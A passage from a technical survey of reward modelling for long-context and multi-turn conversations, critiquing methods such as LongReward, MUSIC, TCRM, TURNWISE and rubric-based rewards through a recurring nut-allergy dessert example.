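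One experiment tested whether the trained reward models are useful for selecting training data. A language model wrote two answers to each of 4,000 long prompts, the reward model picked the better one, and the language model was trained on the chosen answers. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, rose from 34.97 to 35.90 when the trained Con-J chose the answers and fell to 34.56 when the original Con-J did. Qwen3-8B's average rose from 37.81 to 38.01 with the trained Con-J and fell to 37.54 with the original. The changes are in the same direction for both language models, but they are small.

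### The scalar version

Scalar reward models skip the first stage because they have no output format to learn. They train on chosen and rejected replies with the Bradley-Terry loss. The table shows accuracy (%) before and after this training.

| | GRM-Llama3-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Long-RewardBench average | 47.6 → 50.5 | 50.1 → 52.4 |
| Choices between two replies | 56.2 → 58.8 | 71.9 → 72.1 |
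| Document questions | 55.4 → 51.7 | 64.6 → 74.2 |
| Summaries | 47.5 → 65.0 | 80.5 → 73.5 |
| Safety | 64.3 → 56.4 | 59.3 → 52.1 |

Both averages rise by two to three points, but on choices between two replies the Skywork model gets only two more of the 1,000 right. It improves on three of the seven tasks and GRM improves on two, and both get worse on the rest. The paper's conclusion that the method improves scalar models "across all tasks" is therefore wrong. Even before this training, both scalar models had a higher overall average than any generative model reached after its own training.

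Tang and colleagues attribute the small gains to the scalar models' high starting accuracy and the modest amount of long training data. The first reason is not very convincing for a model that gets 28% of the pairs wrong. The scalar models may also have gained less because they never lost points for unreadable verdicts, so training could improve only their judgment. If so, better formatting accounts for much of the generative models' progress.

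A different dataset produced a larger gain. *OpenGenAlign* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) collected 33,000 pairs of answers based on web pages, restaurant data and news articles. OpenAI's o3 compared each pair three times, and the majority verdict became the label. A scalar model built on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on these pairs reached 85.9% accuracy on new pairs from the same sources, compared with 78.1% for the best of eight existing reward models. Part of this lead probably comes from learning o3's preferences, since o3 also labelled the test pairs. The maximum length was 4,096 tokens, so the result provides little evidence about accuracy on much longer inputs.

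### Scoring a long context in pieces

LongRM shortens the context only to create labels. An earlier method shortens it every time it scores a reply. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *LongReward*, had GLM-4, a general-purpose model, rate each reply from 0 to 10 on four qualities and averaged the ratings:

- **Helpfulness:** GLM-4 sees the question and the reply, but not the context.
- **Logicality:** It looks for contradictions and faulty reasoning within the reply, again without the context.
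- **Faithfulness:** It splits the reply into factual statements. A search finds the five most relevant passages of 128 tokens for each one, and GLM-4 decides whether they support it fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). The rating is ten times the average.
- **Completeness:** It extracts relevant information from each 4,096-token section of the context, then checks whether the reply covers it.

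LongReward agreed with human preferences on 66.2% of 464 pairs of replies to long-context questions. A reward model that saw only the question and reply agreed on 58.3%, and GLM-4 agreed on 57.1% when it read the whole context and compared both replies directly. Without either faithfulness or completeness, the two ratings that use the context, LongReward's agreement fell to 57.8%, so most of its advantage depended on them.

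The researchers then used the scores to train answering models. For each prompt, a model wrote ten answers, and the best and worst became a preference pair for direct preference optimisation. Llama-3.1-8B's average on long-context tasks rose from 55.0 to 59.9, compared with 56.2 when the reward model chose the pairs without the context. GLM-4-9B's average rose from 56.6 to 62.1, compared with 59.9 without the context.

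In the dessert conversation, LongReward would probably rate the almond cake highly for helpfulness and logicality, because neither rating takes the allergy into account. The faithfulness rating wouldn't help much either, since the earlier turns don't support the steps of either recipe. The completeness rating could be lower for the almond cake if GLM-4 recognised that the allergy was relevant to a dessert. But completeness is only a quarter of the score, so a four-point difference in it would change the average by one point.

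LongReward is an LLM judge that needs dozens of calls for each reply. Zhang and colleagues planned to train a smaller reward model on its preference pairs, which would move the computation from scoring to training, as LongRM does. *S2L-RM*, another method for long-context tasks, first uses a fact checker to select replies close enough to a reference answer. An ordinary reward model then scores those replies with a short query as its input. This takes little compute, but the fact checker would help with the dessert request only if the reference answer were already nut-free.

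### Methods from 2026

Several newer methods reward answering models for finding the right passages as well as for giving the right answer. In *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026), the answering model has to quote its evidence before it answers. A reward model compares the quotes from all its attempts and rates them from 1 to 5. The right answer counts for 60% of the total reward, the evidence for 30% and the format for 10%. Training with this reward raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average on eight long-context tests from 58.0% to 63.1%. Training without the evidence reward raised it to only 59.2%.

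The team also retrains the reward model every 20 steps on recent attempts in which it gave the evidence a high rating and the answer was right, or a low rating and the answer was wrong. This is meant to keep its ratings accurate as the answering model improves. But it can also reinforce mistakes. If the reward model rates a bad quote highly and the answering model guesses correctly anyway, that attempt is treated as an example of good rating. Selecting attempts this way also requires answers that are clearly right or wrong, which many conversations don't have.

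*LongRLVR* (2026) directly rewards the model for selecting passages that match the known relevant ones. The model soon stopped getting better at finding passages when the reward covered only the final answer. Rewarding only the passage selection improved results quickly at first, but they later declined. *LongR* (2026) uses a frozen 4-billion-parameter model to compute a reward for using the context.

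*LRBench and Judge-R1* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a judge to search a long context in several rounds before giving a verdict. This judge outperforms single-round judges on medical, legal and academic-review cases. For example, a judge of this kind could read the word "almond" in one round and search for "allergy" in the next.

### Errors in the labels

A reward model trained on a stronger model's judgments also learns its mistakes. Taking a majority vote among several judges removes only some of them. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if all five overrate detailed recipes, the vote will have the same bias.

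*OpenGenAlign* gives an idea of how large the errors can be. The trained reward model agreed with o3's labels on 85.9% of the test pairs, while human annotators agreed with o3's labels on 81% of a sample. If the model's disagreements with o3 were unrelated to the humans' disagreements with o3, the model would agree with the humans about 72% of the time. The true figure could be higher or lower.

### Finding a passage and tracking a change

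Padding mainly teaches a reward model to find relevant text among irrelevant text, and some of LongRM's examples make that easy. In the summary task, tags mark the passage that the summary covers, and the prompt includes an instruction to ignore everything else. The safety example printed in the paper also has tags. An ordinary conversation would have no tags around a detail like the nut allergy in turn 1.

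Facts can also change during a conversation. Suppose the user says in turn 12 that a new test has shown they are allergic only to peanuts. The almond cake is now safe, though still too long. A reward model that has learned to rely on the word "allergy" may use only turn 1 and reject the cake for the wrong reason. To judge the cake correctly, the model has to use both statements and treat the later one as replacing part of the earlier one. LongRM could create such examples by keeping both turns in the short version, but its padding alone won't produce them.

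In *MemoryRewardBench*, Tang and colleagues write that current models are "relatively mature" at finding and reasoning over fixed information, and that the best judges differ from the rest in how they handle changing information. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the better set of notes in 91% to 93% of document pairs when the worse set came from a text with important parts removed. In dialogues, where the worse set had skipped updates, it was right in 46% to 84% of pairs, depending on the note-taking system and on whether the final answer was also wrong. But it was also close to chance on documents when the worse notes contained irrelevant material, so changing facts are not the only difficulty. Adding short topic labels to the notes consistently helped the judges the team tested.

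*Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) selects training data with this problem in mind, keeping questions that need two to five pieces of evidence and removing those that a model can answer from just one. It aims to train models to add, combine and revise evidence, not just to read longer inputs. Its examples are still questions about documents, as are most of LongRM's long examples. For its first stage, the LongRM paper lists 5,000 questions that require several passages, 2,000 summaries, 1,000 safety judgments and 500 code explanations, along with 3,000 chat examples that it doesn't describe in detail. In *LongReward*, Zhang and colleagues left lifelong dialogues to future work. The seven benchmarks in *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), a study of training data for long-context reinforcement learning, test document questions and synthetic reasoning problems.

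## Training on pairs that differ across several turns

LongRM adds text around the replies being judged, but its scalar reward models still learn by comparing two final replies. Most public preference data also compare final replies. In the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train several leading reward models, most pairs have a single turn, and those with more turns differ only in the last reply. Training uses the difference between the two scores, so anything a model adds to both for their shared history cancels out. The loss therefore never penalises a model for overrating a conversation that went wrong before the last reply.

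Cost is one reason for using pairs that differ only in the last reply, since annotators take much longer to compare two long conversations than two replies. But the format is also used when a language model does the labelling. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) generated about 105,000 conversations of one to three turns, modelled on Anthropic's dataset, and sampled two candidates only for the last reply. Each pair cost roughly one cent, compared with an estimated $1.30 for human data.

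Li and colleagues developed MUSIC, which generates pairs of whole conversations that differ across several turns, with one conversation in each pair made deliberately worse.

### How MUSIC makes a pair

1. The program picks a conversation from an existing dataset and keeps its first few turns, choosing the number at random. Both new conversations start with this prefix.
2. A language model plays the user and writes the next message, separately for each conversation.
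3. The same model plays the assistant. In one conversation, it simply replies. In the other, a hidden prompt tells it to write a changed instruction that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the user's message. It then writes a good answer to the changed instruction that is a poor answer to the real one.
4. Only the answer goes into the conversation. The changed instruction disappears, so the assistant seems to have misunderstood the user.
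5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for up to five turns and labels the unaltered conversation as chosen.

Nobody checks the labels. They are correct if the hidden prompt works, but a label may be arbitrary if the answer to the changed instruction also satisfies the real request.

The reward model trains on these pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Because the two histories now differ, the part of the score that depends only on the history, c(h), no longer cancels:

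r(h⁺, y⁺) − r(h⁻, y⁻) = [a(y⁺) − a(y⁻)] + [b(h⁺, y⁺) − b(h⁻, y⁻)] + [c(h⁺) − c(h⁻)]

The model can therefore learn to give a lower score to a conversation whose earlier replies were bad, which final-turn pairs can't teach it.

### Two turns of the dessert conversation

Suppose the prefix is turn 1 of the dessert conversation, in which the user mentions the nut allergy and the 80-word limit, asks for a starter, and gets a recipe for soup. In the first simulated turn, the user asks for a dessert in both conversations. The unaltered assistant suggests lemon posset. The other assistant secretly replaces the request with one for a dessert wine and recommends a Sauternes.

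In the second simulated turn, the user with the posset recipe asks whether it will keep overnight, and the assistant says it will. The other user still has no dessert and asks what to serve with the wine. The assistant changes this to a question about storing an open bottle and answers that instead. MUSIC labels the conversation with the posset as better.

The label is right, but it doesn't depend on the allergy. Anyone who saw only the last question and answer in each conversation could tell which conversation was better. The hidden prompt could also produce the almond cake, for example by changing "a dessert" to "a dessert with almonds", but only by chance. The paper lists inconsistency with previous turns among the flaws that MUSIC can create, but the prompt only requires an answer that doesn't suit the user's latest question.

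The simulated users' replies may also reveal which conversation in a pair is worse. A user is likely to repeat the question or complain when the assistant keeps missing the point, and a reward model could learn to lower the score whenever it sees such a reply.

### The experiment

Li and colleagues trained two scalar reward models from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. They trained the first on about 73,000 pairs from the Skywork data, and the second on the same pairs plus 31,000 MUSIC pairs, for which Gemini 1.5 Pro played both the user and the assistant.

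They then used the reward models for best-of-N selection on 1,000 opening prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user, and an ordinary Gemma-2-9B wrote two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro also compared the finished conversations in both orders.

Gemini preferred the conversations selected by the MUSIC-trained model, both on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on reasoning prompts from UltraInteract. The MUSIC-trained model's lead generally grew with the number of candidates. Conversations selected by either reward model easily beat those Gemma produced without selection. The paper plots the win rates, but its text gives only the direction of these differences.

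The team also tested both models on RewardBench, where most items have a single turn. The table shows pairwise accuracy (%).

| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 91.9 | 83.8 | 88.4 | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Skywork and MUSIC | 91.6 | 85.1 | 89.7 | 82.5 | 87.2 |

MUSIC therefore did no harm on short inputs. Almost two-thirds of the average gain comes from the reasoning category. Li and colleagues tentatively attribute this to training on coherent, logically structured dialogues. A simpler possibility is that the MUSIC pairs taught the model to notice when an answer doesn't quite address the question, which would also help on single-turn items.

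The models also differed in how often they saw each pair. Each model trained for 2,500 steps with 64 pairs per step, or 160,000 pairs in total. The baseline therefore made 2.2 passes over the original data, while the other model made 1.5 passes over the combined set. Nemotron-Cascade reports that one pass worked best for its reward model, so too much repetition could explain some of the baseline's deficit.

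### Gemini as generator and judge

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the extra training data and also judged the results. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such overlap can affect judgments. They trained small models on answers from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash, then had GPT-4o and Gemini judge them. With Mistral-7B as the small model, each judge gave the model trained on its answers a win rate that was, on average, 23.6% above the mean of the two judges' win rates for that model. The excess was 5.2% when the larger models supplied only preferences between pairs of answers. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the two judges, it was close to zero even when the small models had trained on their answers.

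The lower figure is closer to MUSIC's setup, where Gemma wrote all the replies that Gemini judged and the reward model could only choose among them. Gemini also wrote both sides of every continuation in the training data, so its style alone didn't distinguish the chosen continuations from the rejected ones. Favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. But the test still measures Gemini's preferences, and nobody compared its verdicts with human ones. Human labels could come from *InterMT* (2025), which includes preferences over multi-turn dialogues that combine text and images. It trains reward models on prefixes of conversations and, separately, on whole conversations that share an opening question but differ from the first reply onward.

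A bigger problem is that Gemini's instructions don't mention consistency between turns, one of the qualities MUSIC is meant to improve. The prompt was adapted from one for single-turn answers and lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The evaluation prompts follow an earlier study, *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), where GPT-4 was the judge and, for Anthropic's prompts, was asked only which dialogue was more helpful. A reward model could do well under either set of instructions by selecting three replies that each answer the latest message well.

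### Why the gain need not come from the history

Best-of-N selection can't use c(h), the part of the score that depends only on the history and that only whole-conversation pairs can train. The candidates at each turn share a history, so c(h) cancels again. A MUSIC-trained model may have learned to give a low score to a conversation containing two irrelevant replies, but this doesn't help it choose the next reply. Its advantage must come from a(y), which depends only on the reply, or from b(h, y), which depends on how the reply fits the history. Even b(h, y) could improve without the model using any turn before the latest message.

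Spreading the flaw over several turns doesn't force the model to use all of them either. The altered conversation ends with an altered reply, so the last exchange is usually enough to rank the pair. The extra flaws also make the pair easier to rank. If a model can tell the altered reply from the unaltered one in 70% of single turns, and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five turns would be right 84% of the time. Pairs this easy soon get a large score gap and then have little influence on training.

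The 2,048-token limit also kept the test to three turns, so an early constraint could come at most two turns before the last reply.

### A control that would tell

Li and colleagues compared training with MUSIC pairs to training without them, so the measured gain includes any benefit from simply having 31,000 extra conversations. A fairer comparison would add a reward model trained on the same number of synthetic pairs, made with the same generator and hidden prompt but with only the last reply altered. If this model did just as well, the flaws in earlier turns would not have helped.

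Another version could alter one reply in the middle of the conversation and then let the assistant continue normally. The last exchange would be equally good in both conversations, so the reward model would have to use an earlier turn to rank them. RankJudge inserts flaws this way, but to test judges rather than to train reward models.

An easy check on the existing data would be to take MUSIC pairs that the model hasn't trained on and delete everything but the last exchange. If the model still ranked nearly all of them correctly, ranking them didn't require the earlier turns.

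Researchers could test whether a trained model tracks an early constraint by having it rank the posset and the almond cake twice, with and without the allergy in the history. Both recipes should meet the word limit, so that the right choice depends only on the allergy. A model should get credit only if it ranks the right recipe first both times. A model that ignored the allergy would score zero, and one that guessed independently each time would score 25%. With 400 such cases, the margin of error would be at most about five points. MUSIC would pass if it beat the last-reply version on this test and still did so when the allergy came earlier in the conversation.

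### Replies that are wrong only in context

Final-turn pairs can also teach a model to use the history if the rejected reply is wrong because of something said earlier. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot*, built such pairs to train a policy. They selected 10,000 user messages that depend on earlier turns, often because of a pronoun or an omitted phrase, and had ChatGPT write three kinds of bad reply:

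- **Neglect:** ChatGPT answers without seeing the history.
- **Hallucination:** It guesses what the missing reference is, again without the history, and answers on that basis.
- **Misunderstanding:** It sees the history but deliberately picks the wrong part of it.

The almond cake is a typical case of neglect, since it would be a good answer if the dessert request had no history. But Parrot's selection step might have missed this request, because "What should I make for dessert?" contains no pronoun and seems complete without the earlier turns.

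The team trained a 13-billion-parameter assistant on the resulting 30,000 pairs with direct preference optimisation, and GPT-4 graded its answers from 1 to 10. On MT-Bench, its score barely changed in the first turn (7.15 to 7.18) but rose from 6.46 to 6.90 in the second. On an eight-turn extension of the benchmark, the score rose from 6.51 to 7.06 in turns 3 to 5 and from 6.63 to 6.72 in turns 6 to 8.

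The gain Sun and colleagues found almost disappears when there is no history, so it is much better evidence that a model learned to use the history than MUSIC's improvement on RewardBench is. But the gain is small in the latest turns, and GPT-4 graded general quality rather than memory. Sun and colleagues also didn't train a reward model. Their pairs would be suitable for training one, but some replies written without the history probably look confused on their own, so the reward model could again ignore the history.

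### Constraining the score at earlier tokens

Nikulkov takes a different route, called temporally coherent reward modeling (TCRM). It keeps ordinary preference pairs and trains the model's output at every token of a reply to predict the final score. If r_k is the output at token k and r_K the output at the last token, the loss is

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + 0.1 · Σ (r_(k−1) − r_k)² + 0.01 · Σ (r_k − r_K)²

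with both sums running over the tokens of both replies. The smoothness term, with weight 0.1, discourages jumps between neighbouring tokens. The lookahead term, with weight 0.01, pulls each output towards the final score. In both terms, training treats the later output as a fixed target, so that the final score doesn't drift towards the early guesses. The best possible output at a token is then the average final score of all replies that begin this way.

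These two terms produce the large gains in accuracy halfway through a reply, but their weights have to stay small to preserve final accuracy. When Nikulkov used only the lookahead term on Llama-3.1-8B, a weight of 0.01 raised halfway accuracy from 53.4% to 77.9% and left final accuracy at about 92.7%. A weight of 1 cut final accuracy to 72.8%.

Better intermediate scores did not improve the final score much. TCRM's average on RewardBench 2 was higher than an ordinary reward model's in five of six comparisons, but only by about one point for the two strongest models that improved. For Qwen3-14B, it was lower, at 71.1 compared with 72.2. An assistant trained with TCRM was no better than one trained with an ordinary reward model, winning 33.7% of comparisons and losing 34.3%, though training took less time and memory.

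TCRM constrains the model's outputs at earlier tokens of the reply, not at earlier turns. Extending it to the history wouldn't help with final-turn pairs, because both sequences are identical up to the last reply, so the model gives the same outputs for both. A single output v would have to predict two final scores, and the value that minimises (v − r⁺)² + (v − r⁻)² is their average. If the posset scores 2 and the almond cake −1, the target at every token of the history is 0.5, whichever recipe follows. In MUSIC pairs, the two conversations have different tokens after the shared prefix, so the lookahead term could train the model to lower its score in the turn where the assistant first goes wrong. Neither paper tests this combination.

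TCRM could already help with diagnosis. In one of Nikulkov's examples, a reply lists the Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of the 8, and the score drops sharply at the wrong number. If a model connects the dessert to the allergy, its score should drop similarly at "almond", and the drop should shrink or disappear when the allergy is removed from turn 1.

### Adding turns when training the policy

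Developers can also skip the reward model and train the policy itself on longer conversations. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) start with a single user message, have GPT-4.1 write related questions or paraphrases of it, and place these before the original message to create a conversation of two to eight turns. For preference pairs, a strong model writes the chosen reply and a weak one writes the rejected reply. The original message stays last so that existing preference pairs remain usable, so the method adds history without requiring the pair to differ in more than one turn.

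The team measured the effect by having GPT-4.1 compare a policy's reply to the last message of a conversation with the policy's reply to the same message without the earlier turns. A win rate below 50% means that the earlier turns made the replies worse. The team trained Olmo 3 7B, an open model, on 10,000 extra conversations, some made by this method and some by having a model talk to itself. They also ran a comparison using the same conversations cut to fewer turns, which MUSIC lacks. The table shows the win rate (%) after supervised fine-tuning and after direct preference optimisation.

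| Longest extra conversation | Fine-tuning | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | 30.1 | 35.0 |
| 1 turn | 40.2 | 38.9 |
| 2 turns | 43.5 | 41.6 |
| 4 turns | 41.8 | 42.9 |
| 8 turns | 41.9 | 40.9 |

Fine-tuning on full-length conversations gained 11.8 points, and fine-tuning on single-turn versions of the same data gained 10.1. In preference optimisation, the gains were 5.9 and 3.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding chat data, whatever its length. The remaining differences are small, and each figure comes from a single run. GPT-4.1 also wrote some of the replies that the policy learned to imitate, so favouritism could affect the results more directly than in MUSIC. *AIR* (2025) also found only a marginal benefit from preference pairs with multi-turn histories, with a gain of 0.7 on the second turn of MT-Bench and none on single-turn benchmarks.

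Doubling the extra data to 20,000 conversations raised the win rate after preference optimisation to 44.2%, with little change in single-turn performance. But fine-tuning on 10,000 conversations made only by the new method lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 76.7% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and from 66.7% to 61.4% on MMLU, which tests knowledge.

Graf and colleagues made every message in the test self-contained, so that the policy could answer it with or without the earlier turns. A policy that ignored the history would write equally good replies in both settings and win about 50% of the time, more than any version of Olmo in the experiment. The improvement could therefore mean that the policy got better at ignoring earlier turns. That would help when the user changes the subject, but not when a reply depends on something the user mentioned earlier, such as a nut allergy.

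## Rubrics that carry early constraints forward

A rubric is a list of criteria that the next reply must meet. A person or a language model writes it after reading the whole conversation once, and the judge then checks each candidate reply against it. For example, if a user mentions a nut allergy in turn 1 and later asks for a dessert, the rubric can include "the dessert must contain no nuts". The rubric writer then does the difficult reading, and the judge doesn't have to find the allergy.

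This also saves computation. Suppose a policy writes 16 replies of 105 tokens to the dessert request. A judge that reads the whole conversation every time processes 57,600 tokens. With an 80-token rubric, the rubric writer reads 3,495 tokens of history once and the judge reads 185 tokens per reply, for a total of 6,455. Reusing the computation for the shared history would shrink this advantage, but a rubric would still let a reward model with a 512-token limit judge turn 20.

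### A rubric for the dessert request

| Criterion | Weight | Almond cake | Lemon posset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains no nuts | 5 | No | Yes |
| Has at most 80 words | 3 | No | Yes |
| Suggests a dessert | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to make it | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives exact quantities | 1 | Yes | No |

A reply's score is the share of the total weight that it earns:

score = Σ wₖ sₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 otherwise. The almond cake scores 4/12, or 0.33, and the posset 11/12, or 0.92.

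The weights matter because if all five criteria counted equally, an almond cake recipe that fitted into 80 words would score 0.8, the same as the posset.

A program can check the criterion "Has at most 80 words" from the reply alone, but the wording "Respects the user's length limit" requires the judge to look up the limit in turn 1. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark for assistants, records the turn in which each constraint first appears and gives each constraint its own checker. It checks its rubric criteria with a program where one is sufficient and with an LLM judge otherwise.

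### One question per conversation

The best evidence that a written criterion helps a judge comes from *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande et al., 2025). Its 273 conversations run up to ten turns, with an average of five turns and about 1,230 words. For each conversation, human annotators wrote a yes-or-no question that a judge can answer from the last reply alone. The table shows the percentage of the time that LLM judges agreed with human raters with and without this question.

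| Task type | What the assistant has to do | Conversations | Without question | With question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | Keep following an instruction from the first turn | 69 | 44.4 | 92.3 |
| Inference memory | Use an earlier detail that the last request doesn't mention | 113 | 37.5 | 94.6 |
| Versioned editing | Revise the right version of a text or plan | 41 | 31.8 | 94.9 |
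| Self-coherence | Stay consistent with its own earlier replies | 50 | 31.1 | 94.1 |
| All | | 273 | 37.3 | 94.0 |

One of the inference-memory conversations closely resembles the dessert example. A user wants an Italian restaurant in Chicago, mentions that his girlfriend has nut allergies, and later asks for dessert recipes to make at home. The judge's question is "does any of the dessert recipes suggested in this response contain any nuts?"

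Without the question, the judge received the full conversation and general criteria for the task type, and it agreed with the human raters on only 37% of the replies. The raters failed about 77% of the replies, so a judge that failed every one would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. For agreement to be as low as 37%, the judge must have approved at least half of the replies that the raters failed.

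The choice of conversations probably contributed to this. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept a conversation only if at least three of six leading assistants failed on it. Their judges, GPT-4o and Claude, came from the same model families as two of those assistants. A model that misses the allergy when writing a recipe will often miss it when judging one.

The 94% agreement also has limits. The annotators had to write questions that current judges could answer, so the benchmark leaves out conversations where even checking the response is hard. Each question also covers only one requirement, so a 300-word nut-free recipe would pass the question about nuts even if the user had asked for a shorter one.

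Human-written questions also take a long time to write. Annotators needed about 74 minutes to finish a conversation and its question when they started from a machine-written draft, and 154 minutes when they started from scratch. At the faster rate, 20,000 training examples would take about 24,500 hours.

### The 2026 update

Scale AI, the company behind MultiChallenge, has since revised the benchmark. Gupta and Siegel (2026) report in *MultiChallenge Update* that switching the judge to Gemini 2.5 Pro raised agreement with human raters by more than five points. They don't give the starting figure, but it was presumably below the original 94%, since the new agreement would otherwise be above 99%. They also revised 54 tasks, about a fifth of the total, to tighten the questions and remove cases where several replies could reasonably pass.

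The next table shows selected scores (%) from Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard as of April 2026.

| Assistant | Score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 75.5 | ±4.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.4 | ±1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 69.2 | ±3.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.4 | ±0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (thinking) | 59.0 | ±0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 46.1 | ±1.1 |

GPT-6 and Gemini 4 came out later, so the best current scores are probably higher. The best assistant in the original paper scored 41.4%, but the judge and the questions have changed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

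Assistants have become much better at recalling a fixed fact than at keeping track of changes. Gemini 3 Pro reached 82% on inference memory, the task type that includes the nut allergy example, but no assistant in Gupta and Siegel's update scored above 57.5% on versioned editing.

### Training an assistant with rubrics

MultiChallenge uses its questions only for testing. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, used rubrics as the reward for training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Since people couldn't write a rubric for every training prompt, the team trained models to write and check them:

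1. **The rubric writer.** The team fine-tuned a copy of Maverick on several thousand rubrics by human experts. An LLM then compared its criteria with the experts' criteria for new prompts. The F1 score rose from 0.64 to 0.79.
2. **The verifier.** Annotators went through replies criterion by criterion, marking each one as met or not met and explaining why. Another copy of Maverick learned to imitate these judgments on about 5,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts then rewarded it for the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'.
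3. **The assistant.** Maverick wrote replies to human-written prompts and received a reward of 1 if the verifier found every criterion met, and 0 otherwise.

The verifier's F1 score for agreement with human labels rose from 0.52 to 0.66 after imitation training and to 0.73 after reinforcement learning, about level with OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.72. Even with the constraint written out, an ordinary model was therefore a mediocre checker until it was trained. MultiChallenge's 94% agreement depends on questions that its annotators deliberately kept easy to answer.

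The table shows the percentage of replies that met every criterion in the AdvancedIF benchmark, and the MultiChallenge score, before and after training the assistant. Experts wrote the AdvancedIF rubrics, and o3-mini checked the replies.

| Test | Average turns | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex instructions in one message | 1.0 | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| Instructions from earlier turns | 7.7 | 51.0 | 56.4 |
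| Instructions in a system prompt | 11.2 | 42.4 | 51.5 |
| MultiChallenge | 5 | 37.4 | 40.3 |

The gains are about as large on dialogues as on single messages, or larger. The MultiChallenge gain amounts to about eight more conversations out of 273, which could be chance. He and colleagues compared the trained assistant only with its starting point, so the results don't show whether rubrics work better than an ordinary reward model trained on the same prompts.

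An all-or-nothing reward based on the verdicts led to an average of 58.1% on AdvancedIF, compared with 53.6% for rewarding the share of criteria met. The reported average for an equal mixture of the two is 55.7%, but its three published scores average 52.8%, which would put it last.

The row for the share of criteria met is also odd. It lists 64.4% for instructions from earlier turns and 49.8% for single messages, but every other model in the paper does better on single messages. The two numbers are probably swapped. If not, partial credit gave by far the best results on multi-turn instructions, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

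An all-or-nothing reward needs a rubric that lists only real requirements, and the dessert rubric lists more than that. With such a reward, the posset would get 0 because it gives no exact quantities. The almond cake would also get 0, so comparing the two would be no use for training.

### Rubrics that change with the conversation

Rubrics for turn 20 are usually written for one fixed history. *Rufus-Air* also uses a pass-or-fail rubric reward and trains only on the reply to the last message of a synthetic conversation. In *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real Portuguese-language chats, GPT-5.2 reads the history, the last request and three strong replies, then writes about 13 criteria. These conversations average only two user messages, so few constraints can come from many turns earlier.

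A fixed rubric can become wrong if the policy also writes the earlier replies. Suppose the rubric for turn 20 requires serving the posset after the 7:30 main course, because that was the time in the recorded conversation. If the policy schedules the main course for 8:00 in turn 7, a consistent reply in turn 20 fails. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a spoken-dialogue version of the benchmark, avoids this problem by giving every assistant the same recorded history and scoring only the last reply. Training on whole conversations requires new rubrics as each conversation develops.

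Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, built CARE, a system that writes a rubric at every turn of a conversation with a distressed user. Before each reply, an 8-billion-parameter model reads the dialogue so far and writes criteria for understanding the user's situation, acknowledging their feelings and helping them move forward. It also sets the weight of each group of criteria, so reassurance might count most in turn 2 and practical advice in turn 8. All candidate replies to the same message share one rubric.

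The rubric writer first learned from 1,500 rubrics written by a language model, then from 2,800 pairs of replies that human annotators had compared. In the second stage, it received a higher reward when its rubric gave the preferred reply a higher score. The same method could teach a writer to look for early constraints. A rubric for the dessert request that left out both the allergy and the word limit would score the almond cake higher, so its writer would get a low reward.

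Policies trained with CARE scored much higher on tests of empathy, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the judge. On one benchmark, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, CARE scored 83.5 and the best earlier method scored 28.1. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the scores were 38.4 and 25.4. This comparison replaces the entire reward, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from writing a new rubric every turn. The benchmarks measure emotional support, so they don't test whether the assistant remembers an instruction.

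Several other systems from 2026 revise rubrics as the policy learns, not as the conversation proceeds. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the rubric writer and the policy together so that the criteria keep separating good replies from bad ones. *RARE* (2026) replaces saturated criteria with checks for remaining differences in quality. Replacing criteria could be risky for an early constraint such as "contains no nuts". Once every sampled reply meets it, the criterion no longer separates them, but replacing it would remove the reward for continuing to avoid nuts.

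### Constraints the writer missed

A rubric can only check the constraints its writer noticed. If the writer overlooks the allergy but finds the word limit, the almond cake scores 4/7 (0.57) and the posset still wins with 6/7 (0.86). If the writer overlooks both, the cake gets a perfect score and the posset gets 0.75.

A faulty rubric causes the same error for every reply, each time the prompt comes up in training, whereas a judge that reads the history itself might detect the allergy on some attempts and not others. A judge that sees only the rubric and the reply can't correct the error. The reward model in the *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) receives the full dialogue as well as an optional rubric, so it could correct the error, but processing the dialogue takes more computation.

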